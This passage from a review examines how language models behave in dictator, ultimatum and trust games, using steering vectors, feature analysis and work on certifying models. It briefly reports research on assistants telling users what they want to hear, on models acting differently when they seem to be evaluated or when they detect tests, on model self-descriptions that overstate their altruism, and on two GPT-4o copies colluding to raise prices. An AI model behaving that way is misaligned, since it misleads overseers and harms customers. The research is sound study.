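Cook and colleagues think that masking works partly by making models rely less on training text about bargaining experiments, and the models' written reasoning gives this some support. They also varied the social distance between the parties across settings, since people tend to give less to strangers. But in the yen story, changing the buyer from an acquaintance to the traveler's best friend made no significant difference. A simpler possible explanation is that a trader has no reason to give money to an institutional buyer, and most people would advise against it too.

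### Steering the model from inside

A steering vector changes a model's choice without changing the prompt. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as selfishness, and record the difference in its internal activity. They then add a multiple of that difference to the model's internal activity while it answers a new question.

Cook and colleagues, who call these control vectors, used pairs that described the model either as "a rationally optimizing agent" or as "a fair and equitable agent". All the pairs came from the currency story, but the resulting vector also worked in the plain dictator game. It moved offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction in which it was applied. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to offer equal splits.

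In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas unrelated to these games, on matters such as charity and helping coworkers, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, this model gave more than people do, but here it gave only $15 of $100 before steering, which is another sign of how much the prompt matters. With the vector added at a strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. The transfer from everyday dilemmas to a money game suggests that the vector captures something broader than a habit of answering "50".

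Steering away from altruism was much less effective. It lowered gifts slightly at first, but they rose again beyond a strength of −2. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Strong steering also damages the answers, and the reasoning may not match the final choice, so this damage could explain some of the odd results.

In some games, the model's wording changed more than its payments. In one, the model had cost the other player $100 and could now pay compensation. When Sun and Zhang raised the vector's strength from 0 to 5, another model's ratings of how altruistic the answers sounded tripled, but the payments rose by only 50%. A separate forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving, yet the model sent less money to a player who had betrayed it. Researchers who score only the model's explanation can therefore misjudge its choice.

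### Finding the features behind a gift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tried to identify which parts of a model's activity produce the choice. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct $100 to divide and a prompt that began "You are a decision maker". The model gave an average of 46.4% with this neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when it said "selfish". They calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely answers, rather than from repeated runs.

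"Generous" added less than three percentage points, so the contrast is mainly between an even split and a selfish one. It provides little evidence about what would make this model give away more than half.

The model processes a prompt in 32 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that mixes many signals. Zhang and colleagues separated these signals with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite such a list as a sum of a few "features" from a very large stock. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity and often corresponds to a recognizable meaning. If δ is the difference in activity between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, and d is a feature's direction, the feature's score is

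A = δ · d.

A large score, positive or negative, means that changing the word moves the activity far along that feature. Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores for this pair of prompts and for eight variations, with different sums or with synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From the features that scored strongly in the same direction every time, they kept the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features.

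A feature can respond to the word "selfish" without affecting the gift. To test for an effect, Zhang and colleagues ran the selfish prompt but replaced the values of the selected features with those recorded under the generous prompt, then did the reverse. Since nothing else changed, any difference in giving had to come from the swap. Giving rose strongly with the generous values and fell strongly with the selfish ones.

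To narrow down which features were responsible, Zhang and colleagues sorted them by whether they were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, or in quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Under the generous prompt, giving 328 "reasoning" features the values they had under the selfish prompt cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the gap between the two prompts. Swapping 327 "quick judgment" features cut it by 1.0 points, and swapping an equally large random set of unclassified features cut it by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues say that their labels only describe when the features are active, so it would be a stretch to conclude that the model deliberates before it shares.

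The researchers then combined the differences in the classified features into a steering vector and tested it in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money that is tripled before it reaches the recipient, who may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. The vector also raised contributions to a shared fund and offers in the ultimatum game.

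As responder, however, the model demanded a larger minimum acceptable share when steered in the "generous" direction. A player who became more generous would have no reason to do that. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, both guilt and envy went up, so the vector seems to push the model towards equal division more than towards altruism. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they induced sadness in the much smaller Qwen3-4B by prompt or by steering. The model gave more as dictator but rejected more unfair offers as responder. Experiments with people have found both effects too.

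The vector might also simply push the model towards certain numbers. Many of the features make the model favor particular words, including "zero", "0", "split" and "50". To check this, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat when the two cost $12 together. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't shift every number the model produces. But these puzzles have correct answers, which may be harder to shift than a free choice between 0 and 100. A stricter check would use a free choice that affects nobody else, such as how to split $100 between a safe and a risky investment. Zhang and colleagues also ran that task, but to study risk preferences rather than to check the vector.

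All the detailed evidence about features comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other steering experiments also used fairly small open-weight models, because steering requires access to a model's internal activity. Outside researchers don't have that access to Claude, GPT or Gemini, so nobody has shown publicly that the same features exist in the models companies are most likely to trust with money.

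## What the choices show about a model's values

Prompts and steering can change what a model gives, but we still need to interpret what it gives when nobody is trying to change it. Suppose a model gives half of $10 as dictator and a researcher concludes that it values fairness. The usual justification is revealed preference, the idea in economics that we can infer what people want from their choices if those choices are consistent. Cook and colleagues rely on this idea but deny that models literally want anything. By "preferences" they mean regular patterns in how a model responds to incentives, norms and context.

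An even split shows that a model values fairness, even in this modest sense, only if several assumptions hold. The model must understand the rules. Its gift must reflect a concern about what each player gets, and that concern must be fairness rather than something else that also produces an even split. The same concern must also guide its choices in situations that don't look like the game.

### What a gift means in people

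Even in people, a gift may depend more on the set-up than on concern for the other player. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both students in each pair $5 and the dictator another $5. In the basic version, dictators could only give money. In others, they could also take some of the other player's $5.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
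|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the last version, both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, and two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took anything.

The option to take money shouldn't affect anyone who gives because they dislike being ahead. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing also prefers giving nothing to taking $1. The share of givers should therefore have stayed at about 71%, but it fell by half. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in an experiment cited by List and published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

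List's explanation is that people use the available options to infer what behavior is expected. When dictators can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish option, and the experimenter who has just handed them money seems to be asking for a gift. Giving nothing looks fairly decent when they can also take. Some concern for the other player remains, since not everyone took as much as possible.

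Asking a model how much of $10 it would transfer may carry the same hint. Researchers could add an option to take, but the result would be hard to interpret, because models may already have learned how people react to it. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, showed GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. It predicted that 77% would give something in the standard game, but only 56% when they could also take. A model that gave less when it could also take might just be reproducing the pattern it predicts for people.

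### Why half?

A model might give half because it wants equal outcomes, because it wants the other player to have money, or because 50 is the obvious number when dividing something. The standard game can't separate these explanations. Dodivers and Rafai repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment but multiplied the gift before it reached the recipient.

For example, suppose a dictator has $10 and each dollar given becomes m dollars for the other player. A dictator who always gives half will give $5 whatever m is. One who wants equal outcomes will give x dollars, where 10 − x = mx, so x = 10 / (1 + m). An altruist who values the other player's dollar at half of their own will give only when m is above 2.

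| Multiplier (m) | Always names half | Wants equal outcomes | Simple altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 | $6.67 | $0 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| 3 | $5 | $2.50 | $10 |

As gifts become more valuable to the recipient, the player who wants equality gives less and the altruist gives more.

Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point, their term for an obvious answer like half, rather than fairness. This weakens the earlier interpretation of the model as fair-minded. They found that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion did. But simple altruism can't fully explain GPT-4o's behavior, because a simple altruist gives everything or nothing, and GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of $100 every time in Wang and colleagues' standard game. It may value each additional dollar for the other player less than the one before, or it may default to half when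 the multiplier gives it no reason to choose another amount.

### Choices without stakes

Altruism normally involves giving something up, and a model that outputs "5" instead of "0" usually gives up nothing. Johnson and Obradovich's promise to buy tokens doesn't clearly solve this problem.

People's choices in hypothetical games partly show how much the lack of real stakes matters. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, 2024) found no significant difference in average giving between paid and hypothetical versions. But the hypothetical gifts clustered more closely around an even split, and very generous gifts were less common. If models are similar, the lack of stakes could explain some of their tendency to give half, but not why some of them give well above half. The comparison is limited because, unlike models, people who imagine giving away $5 know what it is like to lose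 $5.

A model has nothing to lose in these games, which is a good reason not to call it altruistic. This matters less if we only want to know how the model will divide money. A model that negotiates with a supplier, for example, moves its client's real money whether or not it has anything to lose.

### Recalled results

Models are trained on text that includes decades of research on these games, so they may reproduce answers from it. Cook and colleagues warn that a model may act more like an economics student than a player. They found references to this research in the models' written reasoning, but didn't try to separate the effects of recall and preference. Araujo and Uhlig call the copying of published responses "Parrot Mode", and judged from the models' explanations that it plays little to no role.

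A model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence for either view, because the model can cite research that had no effect on the choice or rely on research that it doesn't cite. The offers that Araujo and Uhlig recorded are stronger evidence. Two of the models offered well over half on average, so they can't have copied those offers from typical human results.

GPT-4's predictions in a study by Capraro and colleagues are also evidence against exact recall of published results. Across 94 standard dictator experiments, it predicted an average gift of 42.4%, while people gave 30.6%. Its predictions were no more accurate for experiments published before 2021, which its training data could have included, than for later ones.

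Models probably don't copy published averages, but they may still recognize the type of question and have learned that half is the respectable answer. People also learn norms from others, so an equal split could still reflect a model's values. There is more reason to doubt this if the model follows the norm only when it recognizes the game, as OLMo 2 may have done when it offered much less in the masked version about a currency trader.

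### Misunderstood rules

Some models give for reasons that don't apply to the game they are playing. Phi 4, for example, cited the risk of rejection in a dictator game. The same may be true of the five models in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues that didn't offer more when the recipient could veto the offer.

A model that explains its choice as "fair" doesn't necessarily value fairness. In the ultimatum game, Araujo and Uhlig found that models mostly mentioned fairness as a way to get an offer accepted, which is a selfish reason. Many models kept talking about fairness even when a different stake or opponent led them to abandon the equal split. One DeepSeek answer recommended an equal split to "maximize the total utility for both parties", although any accepted division of the $10 gives the two players the same total.

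Before the model chooses, a researcher can check for such mistakes by asking it what each player would receive under several outcomes. Whether an agent was generous or confused makes little difference to a client who loses money, but confusion is easier to remove, so a newer model that understands the rules may stop giving.

### Training to be agreeable

Training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, and people readily like an even split. Cook and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was evaluating it. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants often told users what they wanted to hear.

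Fairness with this origin can still be real, depending on what the model learned. Children also learn to share partly because adults praise them for it. A model that learned to divide things fairly and a model that learned to give answers the reader will approve of would both give half in the standard game. They should differ when the user seems to prefer a selfish split, because only the first model should still divide things fairly.

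Llama 3.3 70B offered far less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. This result fits the second possibility better, although a model that valued loyalty to its clients on principle would also offer less on their behalf. A disposition that depends on the audience is real but narrower than the word "fairness" suggests, and users need to know when it doesn't apply.

### Predicting behavior outside the games

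Chen, Hansen and Lu make the best case for the method in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. They argue that researchers can estimate a model's preferences from games, retrain the model towards different preferences, and then check whether its behavior changes elsewhere. They base this on a 2025 experiment they ran with Amit Dhanda.

In that experiment, GPT-4o played the ultimatum game, the trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o went through all 18 scenarios 50 times. It chose in both roles and also stated what it expected the other player to do. The researchers then estimated three parameters and compared them with human estimates for the same games:

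| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian weight | about 0 | 0.10 |

The Kantian weight is how much a player favors the action that would work out best if everyone chose it.

We can rewrite the Fehr–Schmidt formula to see what a guilt parameter of 0.67 implies. When a player is ahead, utility equals

(1 − β) × own money + β × other's money.

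With β = 0.67, a player who is ahead values the other player's dollar about twice as much as their own. Guilt is hard to tell apart from altruism in that position. When the player is behind, an altruist still welcomes the other's gains, but an envious player doesn't. GPT-4o's envy estimate therefore counts against pure altruism, whereas Dodivers and Rafai preferred altruism as an explanation for the same model's gifts. The two experiments used different games, so whether GPT-4o is labeled altruistic may depend on which game it plays.

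More seriously, GPT-4o's choices barely responded to the payoffs. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve" because they cooperate a lot but their choices depend little on what they expect the other player to do. A utility function is supposed to describe trade-offs. A player with β = 0.67 would choose $4 for each player over $10 for itself and nothing for the other, but would not choose $3 each. If a model makes the same choice in both cases, the 0.67 summarizes its average behavior without describing a trade-off, and we shouldn't expect it to predict choices under new payoffs.

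The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a few hundred examples generated from a utility function. Each example had a set of payoffs, the best action and a written rationale. One version learned to maximize its own money and the other to give weight to the Kantian rule. When the researchers re-estimated the parameters, each version had moved towards the utility function behind its examples. Both versions' choices also matched their expectations better than the original model's had.

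The Kantian version also changed on tasks unrelated to the games. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Its accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97 on social bias questions where the text contained enough information to answer correctly. Its judgments about dilemmas involving self-driving cars moved closer to people's, but it made up facts as often as before.

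Tests like these matter because a good fit within the games proves little. Chen and colleagues note that a few parameters can summarize almost any set of choices. If the parameters describe something that also guides the model elsewhere, they should help predict what it does in tasks other than those used to estimate them.

However, the fine-tuning results don't show that a model's play predicts its conduct in other tasks when it hasn't been fine-tuned this way. The training changed both, and it could have done so even if they had been unrelated beforehand. The written rationales may have taught the model to reason about general rules, which could help it resist jailbreaks regardless of its guilt parameter. A model fine-tuned on similar moral reasoning without any payoffs would be a useful comparison. To test prediction directly, researchers would have to measure how many models without this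 fine-tuning play the games, then check whether differences in their play match differences in their conduct in other tasks.

In a simulated market, two copies of the unmodified GPT-4o repeatedly set prices after a prompt told them not to undermine profits. They cooperated, and prices drifted up to the level a monopolist would charge, and sometimes higher. This resembles GPT-4o's cooperation in the games, but it hurts customers, who have no counterpart in a two-player game. A model can therefore show concern for the other player without showing concern for everyone its choices affect. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion.

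Evidence also suggests that a model's equal split in these games may not carry over to other decisions about fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) concludes that models, unlike people, rarely minimize inequality when they allocate resources. A stronger test would have the same models play the games and allocate resources.

### Using games to certify models

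Chen and colleagues want accredited evaluators to use such games to certify models before companies deploy them. An evaluator would vary the payoffs, roles and wording to estimate a model's preferences, then test the model in simulations of its intended use. Developers whose models passed, and who disclosed how they train on human feedback, would gain a legal presumption that they weren't negligent if the model later caused harm. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certification.

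The obvious way to cheat on these tests is to train a model to recognize the famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing test games from a very large set of payoffs and settings, and counting play that ignores payoffs as a warning sign. They would treat deliberate test detection the way the law treats devices that cheat on car emissions tests.

Each certificate would cover one version of a model with a particular system prompt, set of tools, field of use and level of authority, and it would expire when any of these changed. This is sensible, given how much a prompt can alter a model's choices. It also means the certificate would describe a deployed system rather than the values of a model in general. If evaluators have a realistic simulation of the deployment, they will probably learn more from it than from the games, though the games could still be a quick first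 screen.

### Self-descriptions

A model's answers about its values may not match its choices, although asking is easier than running games. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared self-descriptions and choices in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism and averaged 77.5% of the maximum score. In the behavioral task, they picked the option that favored others 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap" and finds that 18 of the models overstate their altruism by more than five percentage points.

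The behavioral task had 17 scenarios with two options each, such as splitting $10 evenly or keeping it all, or spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move. Some of the choices resembled those in a dictator game, but the task was not one. The prompt asked the model to advise a friend, so the choices show what it recommends to others. In one scenario a stranger is drowning, and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Advice to wait counts as selfish, though it may save the friend's life.

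The two percentages also measure different things. One is a level of agreement on a seven-point scale, and the other is a share of choices that depends on how demanding the scenarios are. With easier scenarios, the gap could disappear without any change in the models. In a pilot that included a balanced option, the models chose it every time, so the 65.6% partly reflects the removal of that option.

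The correlation between how altruistic models said they were and how often they chose the altruistic option was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With only 24 models, that is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. At the extremes, Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% and chose it 62% of the time. Self-descriptions are therefore a poor substitute for observing choices, but the average gap of 12 points between the two doesn't show how much any particular model exaggerates.

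### Whether models should match people

Most of these experiments compare models with human averages. This makes sense for a model that stands in for human subjects, though such a model should also reproduce the spread of human choices. The comparison makes less sense for a model that acts on someone's behalf, because what people do differs from what they think is right.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how socially appropriate it was for a dictator to give each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half rated a human dictator, and the rest rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the answers reflect what people believe others approve of.

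People rated the even split as most appropriate whether a person or a model made the gift. Human dictators give only 28% on average, so a model that matched human behavior would give less than people think it should. People also rated every gift from £0 to £7, including the even split, as less appropriate when it came from a model, which suggests that some of them disliked delegating the decision to a model at all.

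In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half the money if a model had made it, even though the responder would lose money by rejecting it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person the model represents. Participants judged rejections of low offers about the same whether a person or a model had made the offer, and they had no objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

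By this standard, a model shouldn't give away most of its client's money either. But the participants judged as bystanders, and someone who delegates a negotiation may want a harder bargain than bystanders would approve of. Both samples also came from rich Western countries, and norms may differ elsewhere.
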